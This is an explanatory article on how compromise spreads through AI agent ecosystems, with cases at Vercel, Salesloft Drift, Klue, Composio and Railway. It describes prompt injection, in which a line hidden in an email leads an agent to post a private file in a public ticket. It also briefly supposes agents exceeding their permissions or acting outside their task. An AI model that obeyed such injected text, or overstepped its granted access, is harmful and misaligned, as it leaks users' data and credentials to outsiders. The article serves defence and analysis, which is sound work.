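# Cascading compromise in AI agent ecosystems: how one weak component gives access to other environments

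## What connects an AI agent to other systems?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or querying a database. Most of an agent's usefulness comes from things outside the model, such as mailboxes, code repositories, software packages and cloud accounts, which belong to many organisations. The agent reaches each of these through a trust relationship, which here means any arrangement where one system accepts code, data, instructions or credentials from another.

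In a cascading compromise, control of one component gives access to another, across at least one boundary between systems or organisations. The party in control may be a human attacker or an agent acting outside its task. The subject became prominent in July 2026 with an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

In a cascading compromise, an intruder gains access to one system and the intrusion spreads to others. If a thief copies one mail provider's customer list and gets no further, that is a single breach. A power failure at a cloud provider's data centre that takes a thousand customers offline is a shared outage, because nobody has gained access to anything.

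The field does not always separate cascading failure from cascading compromise. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "cascading failures" in its list for agents. According to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the entry concerns errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice and passes the wrong total to three others causes a cascading failure without any compromise. One event can also involve both. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system strains. This overload is a failure. The compromise starts when an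 agent in the strained system picks a malicious outside tool, which injects instructions and compromises a neighbouring agent.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a software company tells her agent, "A customer emailed this morning about a crash, so check whether our code explains it and open a ticket."

The model and the software around it both handle the engineer's request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool, observing the result and repeating. In the paper, the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. Here, "agent software" refers to both. The agent software sends the request and a list of available tools to the model, which usually runs on the model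 provider's computers. The model returns text that names a tool and what to search for. The agent software then calls the tool, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly.

The mail tool comes from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. This protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that runs the agent the "host". The host creates a separate client for each server, and by design no server can read the whole conversation or look into another server. But the host combines the results from all the servers for the model. The text of the customer's email therefore reaches a model that can also call the code-search tool, even though the mail and code-search servers are isolated from each other.

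The email contains an error report, and the model next requests a search of the company's private repository. The search goes through an integration service, a company that stores customers' credentials so that agents can use many applications through one connection. The engineer has also installed a skill for crash reports. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent, and this one includes a script that needs a software library. The agent software downloads the library from a package registry, a public store from which programs fetch code by name. The script then downloads a dataset of old crash reports from a hosting platform and compares the customer's crash with it. To reproduce the fault, the agent starts a test machine in the company's cloud account. Finally, it writes up its findings and files the ticket in a tracker where the customer can follow progress.

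The engineer sees only her one-sentence request and the resulting ticket. To produce that ticket, her company has relied on the model provider, the mail provider, the code host, the integration service, the skill's author, the registry, the library's author, the dataset's host and uploader, the cloud provider, and the company that runs the tracker. She chose some of these herself, but the library came with the skill, and she may never have heard of its author.

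### Who holds the keys

Each service in that chain has to check that the request is allowed. The mailbox usually does this through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs photos from a customer's account at a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the customer gives the printing service her password, which it must store and which gives it access to everything in the account. If she has given the password to several services, she can't revoke access for one without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any of them exposes the whole account.

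With OAuth, the engineer signs in on the mail provider's own page and approves the application there. This approval is called an OAuth grant, and it permits one application to act in a user's account at another service without the user sharing the password. The provider's authorisation server then issues an access token, a string that the application sends with each request. The token has a limited scope (reading mail, say, but not sending it) and a set lifetime. The application may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and which it sends only to the authorisation server to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. It can do this without the engineer present.

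OAuth reduces the risk of connecting an application to a mailbox, because the application stores a token instead of the password. But anyone who copies the token can use it to open the mailbox. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires implementers to plan for stolen tokens, which make an attacker's requests look legitimate to the service that receives them.

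The same rules limit where a token works. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it must not forward them to another service. When the mail server in the example runs remotely, the agent software therefore uses one token with the MCP server, and the MCP server uses another with the mail provider. A thief who copies the first token cannot use it with the mail provider but can still use it to request mail through the MCP server, so separate tokens limit the damage but do not prevent it.

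Programs also need access of their own, with no user to approve it. An API key is a secret string that identifies a program to a service, and it usually stays valid until someone revokes it. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, and the agent's test machine would typically start under one. OAuth also covers this case; as Hardt describes it, an application acting on its own behalf presents its own credentials.

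| Credential | What it opens in the example | Who holds it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | The mailbox or the repository, within the approved scope | The program that calls the service: an MCP server or the integration service | At its expiry, or earlier if the issuer revokes it |
| Refresh token | New access tokens for the same account | The same program, for as long as the connection lasts | When the issuer revokes or replaces it |
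| API key | The model provider's service | The agent software, often in a settings file | Usually when someone revokes it |
| Service account | Test machines in the cloud account | The program that runs under that identity | When the company removes the account or its keys |

The engineer gave her approval once and holds none of these credentials. Software at several companies stores them, and the integration service also stores credentials for all its other customers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agent systems are attractive targets because they hold prompts, company data and keys together, and that thieves obtain keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Agents' credentials are not entirely separate from those of ordinary staff either, as the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, expects many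 companies to connect MCP authorisation to the OAuth and identity systems they already run.

### What can cross a boundary

In the example, code, data, instructions and credentials pass between systems. Code passes when the agent software downloads the library and runs the skill's script, which then has whatever access the engineer's machine gives it. The email, the repository's files and the old crash reports carry data. The engineer's sentence and the skill's text carry instructions. Credentials pass whenever one program presents a token or key to another.

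Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. A well-built database query, for example, marks the user's input as data, so the database engine never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such mark. It only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, so nothing inside it enforces a boundary between data and instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application, and the model may comply.

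Any channel that carries data to an agent may also carry instructions, including replies from tools. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a two-way connection through which a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. Mostafavi (2026) writes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that natural language in these systems is at once the input, the control logic and the means by which components communicate.

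A compromise spreads between systems when an attacker uses one of the four kinds of connection to gain another. A hostile library is code, but once it runs on the engineer's machine, it can read a token from a settings file. The token is a credential, and if it allows writing to a repository, the attacker can alter the code there, which other people's machines then download. An inspection that covers only one kind of connection, such as a virus scan of packages, will not detect the theft of the token.

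### Borrowed authority and stolen access

An outsider can benefit from someone else's access in two quite different ways. In the first, the outsider never holds the access at all.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave this pattern its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operators gave it permission to write in its home directory so it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, because the compiler had permission to write there even though the customer did not.

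Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and its own special permission, without being able to indicate which one it was using for which file. No single line of its code was wrong. A program in this position is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and can be induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to give the compiler a direct permission for one particular output file instead of a file name. The compiler could then write only to that file on the customer's behalf.

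An agent with access to a private repository can, like the compiler, be tricked into misusing that access whenever it reads a stranger's email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers can repair a classic confused deputy, he argues, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and the harm. He bases this on how models process text, not on measurements of how often any particular model is tricked. He therefore emphasizes limits outside the model, which hold whatever the model has read.

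In the second pattern, the intruder takes the access found on the first compromised system and uses it to reach others, which is called lateral movement. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists stolen application access tokens among the methods, since services accept them in place of a login. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of a company whose agent sorts customer-support requests. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without much review. An attacker then compromises that component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at the start, and because little separates it from adjacent agents, the attacker reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

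A component's blast radius is the set of systems and data that an intruder who controls it can reach. The blast radius of the scheduling component included the refund system, which would be hard to guess from the component's name.

### How harmless permissions form a path

To carry out the engineer's request, the agent needs permission to read incoming mail, read the private repository, and write tickets that the customer can see. A security reviewer who looked at any one of these permissions alone would probably approve it.

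In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The engineer's agent has all three, and anyone can send it an email. Suppose a sender adds a line below an ordinary crash report, asking for the contents of a private file to appear in the ticket. If the model follows that instruction, the agent fetches the file and posts it where the sender can read it.

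Every check succeeds. The mail provider and the code host each receive a valid token, and the tracker accepts a properly formed ticket from a user with the right to file one. The sender has stolen no credential and exploited no programming error, and the agent is a confused deputy. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, a general property of attacks on agents is that the harm comes from the combination of authorised actions and not from any single one.

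So far this is a leak from one company. It becomes a cascading compromise if the file contains an API key for the cloud account, as settings files sometimes do. The sender can then use the key from his own computer, without the agent, to move laterally into the cloud account. The instructions arrived in the email, the data left in the ticket, and a credential in that data gave access to the next system.

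Models can behave differently from one run to the next, so the hostile instruction may fail. Willison acknowledges this but objects to relying on it, because an attacker can phrase the instruction in endlessly many ways and needs only one to work. He also notes that a single connection can grant all three permissions. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests on the code-hosting site.

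Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* turns the observation into a rule of thumb that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Its third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending them out. This makes sense, because an agent that deletes a repository on a stranger's orders does harm without communicating anything. Under either version, the engineer has to give up one of the three properties. For example, she could keep the ticket internal and write to the customer herself.

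## How does a stolen sign-in token open another company's systems?

Limiting what an agent may do in one session protects the engineer against hostile text in her mailbox, but does little to protect the tokens that other companies store on her behalf. A thief who copies one of those tokens can use it without tricking the agent. Between August 2025 and June 2026, intruders broke into several software suppliers, stole the tokens stored there, and used them to read customers' data.

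### From the consent screen to the refresh token

Suppose the engineer gives a new AI tool an OAuth grant to her work Google account. She signs in on Google's page with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone, and Google lists the scopes the tool requests. When she clicks Allow, Google sends her browser back to the tool with a single-use code that expires within minutes. The tool's server exchanges this code for an access token and, if the tool requested lasting access, a refresh token. During the exchange, the server also presents a secret that the tool's maker received when it registered the tool with Google.

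The tool no longer needs the engineer's password or phone. Each time its access token expires, typically after about an hour, it uses the refresh token to get another. Google checks that the refresh token is valid, that it belongs to this tool and that nobody has withdrawn the engineer's consent. The tool can keep renewing its access this way for months without her doing anything.

This is why a stolen refresh token can survive a password change. The password proves the engineer's identity at the sign-in page, and the thief never goes there. Some providers cancel certain grants when a user changes her password, so survival depends on the provider's rules, but the OAuth standard does not require them to. Multi-factor authentication fails for the same reason. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, makes the point in an article for The Hacker News: the attacker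 isn't logging in, only presenting a token the user has already approved. The engineer passed the second check when she clicked Allow, and whoever holds the token later gets the benefit of it. (An issuer can bind a token to the program that received it, which stops a plain copy from working.)

A thief who copies a refresh token may not be able to use it without the tool's own secret. The tool's maker has that secret and the refresh tokens of every user who clicked Allow, so a thief gains more by breaking into the maker than by attacking users one at a time.

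How much access a stolen token gives depends on its scopes and on who approved them. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes applications that inherit the user's privileges, so a grant from a sales director can expose far more customer records than the same grant from a new trainee. Users rarely need to ask anyone before approving an application. According to Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026), clicking Allow on a Google account neither notifies the IT department nor prompts a review of the permissions.

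Some attackers ask users for access directly instead of stealing a token. In the campaigns that Microsoft observed from mid-2025, callers posing as IT support talked employees through the consent screen for a malicious application disguised as a data-loading tool from Salesforce, the customer-database company. Material Security found an application named "gamma.com.ai" in several of its customers' environments. Users had connected it believing it was Gamma, a popular AI presentation tool, but an unrelated developer had registered it. A careful review of new applications might catch either of these, but it would not catch a token stolen from a genuine tool, because nothing is wrong with the tool when it is approved.

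### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a self-serve product whose agents wrote documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in other applications through an outside service. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, the business version of Google's mail and documents, appear to have let one employee grant such broad access. Context.ai is an interested party, and CyberScoop noted that each company partly blamed the other.

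The intrusion probably began on the computer of a Context.ai employee. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) identifies a February 2026 infection with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens. CyberScoop reports that the employee had been searching for ways to cheat at the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, calls the infection the "likely" origin. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks it as confirmed, citing Context.ai's bulletin among other sources, but Context.ai does not mention malware in its statement of 19 April.

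The companies' own accounts describe what happened from March onwards. An intruder got into the environment that Context.ai rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. Context.ai noticed, stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer, closed the environment and retired the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users. Closing the environment had not disabled those tokens, because shutting down a server does not cancel copies already taken from it, and the issuer has to revoke them.

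One of those tokens belonged to the Vercel employee. According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into a Vercel environment, and then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. The second step is the least clear, because a Google token gives access to mail and files at Google but does not by itself open a Vercel account, and the bulletin does not explain how the attacker got from one to the other. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have used the company's shared sign-in, found credentials in mail or documents, or gone through another connected tool.

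An environment variable is a setting that a hosting platform passes to a customer's program when it builds or runs the program. Developers routinely store database passwords, payment keys and API keys in these variables. Trend Micro estimates that a single Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 of them. A small business that had never used Context.ai could therefore have its database key stolen because an employee at its hosting company had tried Context.ai's slide-making tool.

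Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive". In earlier wording that Borecraft (2026) summarises, Vercel said that it stores sensitive variables in a way that prevents anyone from reading them back, and that it had no evidence of access to their values. Ordinary variables were probably encrypted too. Trend Micro lists them as unencrypted in a table, but on the same page it reports a statement by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that the company encrypts all variables in storage. Rauch's statement fits the bulletin better, because the attacker had to decrypt the values. Ordinary variables were vulnerable because Vercel's systems would decrypt them for someone with the right internal access.

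At the time, new variables were not marked "sensitive" by default, so developers had to remember to tick a box for each secret they wanted to protect. According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), Vercel announced on 20 April that it was making "sensitive" the default.

Vercel has never published the number of customers who lost variables. It first reported a limited subset, then found a few more accounts. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not seem to have started on its systems. Those separate compromises may have a related cause. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) quotes Rauch as saying that the attacker was active beyond Context.ai and that malware was spreading to computers in search of tokens, including keys to Vercel accounts. Vercel thought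 the Context.ai theft might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

The damage could have been much worse, because Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework that developers around the world download to build websites. An attacker who altered it could have gained access to their software too. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security firm Socket to check its published packages, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

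It is harder to establish whether anyone used the stolen keys. One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, said that OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about a leaked API key that, by his account, had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report and not a forensic finding, which seems right, but it is the only published sign that a key from this breach had spread further. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, also offered Vercel data for sale on a criminal forum, but known members of the group denied involvement.

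Readers who look up the case may find an outdated timeline. On 20 April, Trend Micro dated the original compromise to June 2024, marked that date as confirmed, and concluded that the attacker had gone unnoticed for about 22 months. The next day it corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its claim that customers' secrets were exposed across the whole platform, since the attacker had needed access to each team separately.

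### One supplier, many customers

The Vercel attack relied on one employee's grant, but in the Salesloft Drift case of August 2025, the attackers used tokens from many companies at once. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes sales software. Companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes the theft of OAuth and refresh tokens associated with Drift. Microsoft traces the theft to compromised Drift credentials, which the attackers used to obtain the secrets for the Salesforce connections.

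*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce records and then searched them for credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing business data. Google's analysts believe the attacker mainly wanted these credentials, which could give access to further systems.

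On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. Eight days later Larsen and colleagues reported that the problem went beyond Salesforce. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens gave access only to the mailboxes connected to Drift.

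Elastic, a search-software company, found that one of its email accounts could have been read through Drift Email. It scanned the inbox, found a few messages containing credentials that might still work, and warned the customers concerned. The compromise reached Elastic through Salesloft and could have spread to Elastic's customers, although Elastic does not report that it did.

Attackers repeated the method in November 2025 with applications from Gainsight, another supplier whose products connect to Salesforce, according to Microsoft. In June 2026, attackers breached Klue, which collects intelligence about its customers' competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an intruder used a compromised GitHub access token to add code to the service that ran Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.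 CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder obtained the GitHub token.

Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, reports that Klue had created that first credential to test an integration it later abandoned, and that the credential stayed active long after anyone needed it. The intruder also used the refresh step. Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data* (2026) reports that the intruder used the stolen credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens, which allowed direct queries of customers' records.

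The theft took about a day. The intruder added the code on 11 June, and on 12 June Salesforce alerted Klue to suspicious activity from its integration service. Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning, but the intruder had already taken the data. Salesforce blocked the Klue application on 17 June (Salesforce, 2026). Huntress advises victims to end all active sessions as well as remove the integration, because an intruder may have opened sessions that stay active after the integration is removed. The records stolen from Huntress contained business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but no data from its security products. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists the password manager LastPass and several security companies among the other victims.

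The evidence on Anodot, a business analytics company, is thinner. Mitiga's *ShinyHunters, Snowflake and Rockstar* (2026) notes that on 4 April 2026 Anodot's status page showed all its data collectors down, including the one for Snowflake. Three days later, there were reports that thieves had stolen authentication tokens from an integration supplier. According to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), Snowflake confirmed unusual activity at a small number of customers, linked it to an outside integration, and denied any breach of its own systems. The video site Vimeo named Anodot as the source of its data theft, according to The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach*. Anodot did not answer The Record's questions. Nobody has published what the tokens allowed or whether they were OAuth tokens.

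| Case | What the stolen tokens permitted | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | "Allow All" access to one employee's Google Workspace account, by Context.ai's account | Vercel and an unpublished number of its customers |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Queries of customers' Salesforce records; reading of connected mailboxes | Over 700 potentially, as Google told The Hacker News |
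| Anodot, 2026 | Unpublished, but enough to take data from Snowflake accounts | More than a dozen reported, according to Mitiga |
| Klue, 2026 | Queries of customers' Salesforce records and, at Huntress, of the sales-call service Gong | About two dozen confirmed and 195 alleged, according to SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* |

These counts are not comparable. Google's figure for Drift covers organisations that the campaign may have affected, some of which may have lost nothing. The two dozen for Klue are companies that chose to come forward. The much larger Klue figure comes from a second criminal party, which said it had obtained the stolen data and named nearly 200 companies. Huntress reported this claim but could not verify it at the time. For Anodot, the attackers claimed "dozens of companies" in TechRadar's *Third-party integration tool Anodot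 data breach hits Snowflake customers*, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate. All of these figures are for organisations rather than people. Vimeo's share of the Anodot theft alone included about 119,000 email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Vimeo Data Breach*.

In the Salesforce cases, Microsoft found that the thieves' activity often looked like the integration's normal work and set off none of the usual sign-in alarms, so a company monitoring only its logins would have missed it. Salesforce's quick warning to Klue suggests that monitoring what an application does with its access works better, although the warning, which came within a day, was too late to protect the data.

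Klue and Anodot are not AI agents, and the thieves did not need a language model to use the tokens. Agents increase the number of these access grants and can use them without a thief being involved. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security article by a Material Security writer, groups the Vercel breach with a later one at Composio, an integration service for agents. It argues that an agent with broader permissions than its task requires could follow the same path by mistake, from a mailbox to a password to another system, but it gives no case in which this happened.

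### How many companies monitor their grants

The most quoted figures come from a Material Security survey of only 45 security leaders. *Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that 45% of them said they were neglecting the governance of OAuth applications, and another 33% relied on manual processes. Four in five rated automating this work a significant or critical priority. The first figure represents about 20 people. Even a random sample of 45 would have a margin of error of nearly 15 percentage points either way, and Hutchinson does not explain how the company chose its respondents. The article in The Hacker News leaves out the sample size and reports "neglecting" as doing nothing to monitor grants at scale.

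By contrast, in a larger survey by Vorlon, another security vendor, 89.2% of 500 US chief information security officers claimed strong or comprehensive governance of OAuth tokens, according to *Vorlon survey finds SaaS AI security gaps among CISOs* (Williams, 2026). In 2025, 99.4% also had at least one security incident involving cloud applications or AI, by their own report. Such a high rate suggests a broad definition of an incident, so it is weak evidence of bad governance. Together, the two surveys mostly show how much the results depend on whom a vendor asks and how it words the question.

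Material Security examined 22,332 applications connected to 21 companies' Google Workspace environments and found that 47.2% had been inactive for 90 days but still had their permissions. About a quarter held scopes that Google classes as restricted, such as full access to mail or files. Another 1,064 applications had no current users but still held valid credentials from people who had left, changed jobs or stopped using the tool. Of the 356 public applications that Material Security classed as AI and automation, 325 first appeared in 2024 or later.

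All 21 companies were Material Security's customers, so they may not be typical. Companies that pay for such monitoring probably have fewer leftover grants than those that don't. Yet several still had active grants for Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant that had already shut down. These grants included permission to read and change employees' email and calendars.

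## What happens when a service that holds many customers' keys is breached?

Drift and Klue stored tokens mainly for Salesforce, so the thieves mainly got sales records. An integration service for AI agents stores tokens for many unrelated applications. Composio, which was breached in May 2026, could connect agents to at least a hundred of them.

### Why agents need a key store

The engineer's agent needed access to a mailbox, a code host and a ticket tracker to carry out one request. A developer who builds such an agent from scratch has to register it with each provider, write the sign-in step, store every user's tokens, renew them as they expire, and fix the connection whenever a provider changes its interface. An integration service does this work once and sells it to many developers.

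Demand for such connections is likely to grow. Ted Shorter, chief technology officer of the security company Keyfactor, argues in IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) that AI is pushing more companies to link their systems with long-lived API keys, which he calls "fixed passwords".

An integration service has to store tokens in a form it can recover, because it must present the real token to GitHub or Google whenever an agent makes a call. A website only has to check a password, so it can store a scrambled version that nobody can easily turn back into the original. As at Vercel, encryption doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the system that does the decrypting.

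Storing many customers' credentials in one service can make thefts larger without increasing the average number of credentials stolen. If a hundred developers each store 1,000 credentials, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing them all, thieves get an average of 1,000 credentials a year. If one service stores all 100,000 and has the same chance of losing them, the average is the same, but a single breach exposes all 100,000. A specialist service may also protect credentials better than a small start-up would. But thieves will put far more effort into stealing 100,000 credentials than 1,000, and one breach can affect companies that have nothing else in common.

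### The Composio breach

Composio (2026) described a breach of its systems in a security bulletin published on 21 May and updated over the following week. The attacker tried many combinations of attacks generated by a language model until one gave access to an internal AI tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report faults in its connectors, the software that links its platform to outside applications. The attacker then used the tool to get elevated access to the automated systems that repair those faults.

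Next, the attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools. A tool definition normally describes a tool and what should run when an agent calls it. After further steps, the attacker could run any code in the sandbox, which Composio had designed to isolate running code from other systems.

A company with a hundred connectors needs to know when one breaks, and automatic repair saves its engineers from fixing every fault by hand. But repairing a connector can mean changing what the platform runs, so an intruder who controlled the monitoring tool was only a few steps from changing the platform too. If the tool had only been able to send fault reports to a person, compromising it would have given the intruder much less access.

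Composio doesn't explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to the stored credentials. It does describe another route into some of its secondary systems, which accepted "magic links", emailed links that sign in whoever opens them. The attacker obtained certain Composio employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get these links. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) reconstructs the attack with this step first, with one employee's Gmail token opening the monitoring tool. Composio, however, describes the first foothold separately and says that the attacker abused the magic links from its staging system, used to test software before release.

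Almost all of the stolen connections were to GitHub. Composio lists 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and 29 others across two dozen connectors. Of those 29, 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections. The listed connections add up to 5,042, which implies that it held about 1.7 million. Because the percentage is rounded, the real figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 million to 2 million.

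A cache that the attacker probably reached also held 5,241 customer API keys for Composio itself. Kapoor counts these keys as stolen, along with the GitHub tokens, for a total of 10,242 credentials, but Composio reports only that the keys were at higher risk. If the attacker copied them, the damage could exceed the 0.3%, because one API key might have exposed the access tokens of many users. A setting in Composio's interface let customers read their users' tokens in full until Composio disabled it after the breach. Composio hasn't reported that any tokens were taken this way.

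Depending on its scopes, a GitHub token can let someone read and change private code and the automated workflows that build and release it. One of the stolen tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. Composio also publishes packages that developers install in their own software, and an attacker who altered those could have reached many more companies. Composio checked the packages and found no tampering. But it hasn't disclosed what the attacker did with customers' GitHub tokens, so nobody outside the company can tell how many private repositories the attacker opened.

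### From Composio to Hyperagent's users

Hyperagent, a service for running AI agents, used Composio to connect the agents to its users' accounts. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the attacker did not affect Hyperagent's systems or code. Its users were still exposed because Composio held their tokens.

Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers, and Hyperagent notified them the next day. On 23 May, Hyperagent found more unusual activity related to its Composio account. By then, Composio could no longer rule out that the attacker had reached other kinds of token, possibly from 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the start of the period for which it had told customers to check their GitHub activity.

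Hyperagent responded by switching off every integration that ran through Composio and advising users to treat all accounts connected that way as exposed, though it had no confirmation that anyone had misused a token. For most users, the only certain harm was that their agents lost access to those accounts.

Cleanup was awkward because each connection involved three companies. Composio revoked what OAuth access it could, but users who had pasted in an API key, such as one for Telegram or Vercel, had to revoke it at the provider themselves. Disconnecting an account on Hyperagent's settings page removed the credential only from Hyperagent. Users also had to look for Composio in their Google permissions, so someone searching for Hyperagent could have missed the right entry.

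Hyperagent now encourages users to connect services directly through skills, and it's building its own integrations for Google and GitHub. It stores the credentials for these itself, so a future breach at Composio won't expose them, but a breach at Hyperagent could.

### The platforms breached in autumn 2026

Hosting platforms such as Vercel also hold many customers' keys, and in October 2026 attackers targeted many more of these platforms. Read and McCarthy's *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (2026) lists at least nine that disclosed incidents that month. Both work for the cloud-security company Wiz, whose list later grew to 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. One of the listed platforms, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

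Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz found no flaw shared by all the platforms and too little evidence to attribute the attacks to a single group. But in the cases with public details, the attackers all searched for stored environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models.

Railway, which hosts applications, has given the fullest account. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker partly escaped from the isolated space where Railway builds customers' programs and read a credential from the shared machine underneath. Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, but it also worked on an internal scheduling system, which stored records of other builds, including some of their secrets. Railway also runs some of its own services on its platform,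 so the credential gave access to a copy of its internal source code too.

Railway replaced the credential that evening and believed it had closed the path, but it didn't yet know that the attacker had the code. iTnews reports that the attacker studied the code, found a misconfigured identity setting, and from there reached a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. Railway evicted the attacker about 26 hours after the first exploit. By then the attacker had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and had taken tokens for accounts that 1,852 users had linked to Railway.

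Northflank, which runs customers' applications and databases, has disclosed much less. It stored secrets for individual programs, groups of programs and whole accounts. On 30 October, Wiz sent Northflank a threat alert at 11:43 UTC, and about two hours later Northflank told customers to replace their environment variables immediately. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) soon advised customers to assume that the attacker had decrypted every variable. This precaution doesn't establish that every customer lost secrets, but several users confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. As of 31 October, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), the company had not disclosed how the attacker got in, how many customers the breach affected or which AI providers' keys were involved.

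Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, and stores the environment variables they use. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports that an attacker accessed these variables for some organisations. Allam wrote on 1 November that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the affected account owners, but did not describe the exploit or say how many organisations were affected.

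The intruder who breached WorkOS reached only an internal tool that its sales staff used to look up customers. This could have been the most serious case, because WorkOS supplies sign-in, user directories and integrations to other software companies. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists the failures that allowed the breach. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's interface, which accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines, and nothing limited how fast a program could extract records. The intruder first gained access on 25 October, five days before an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

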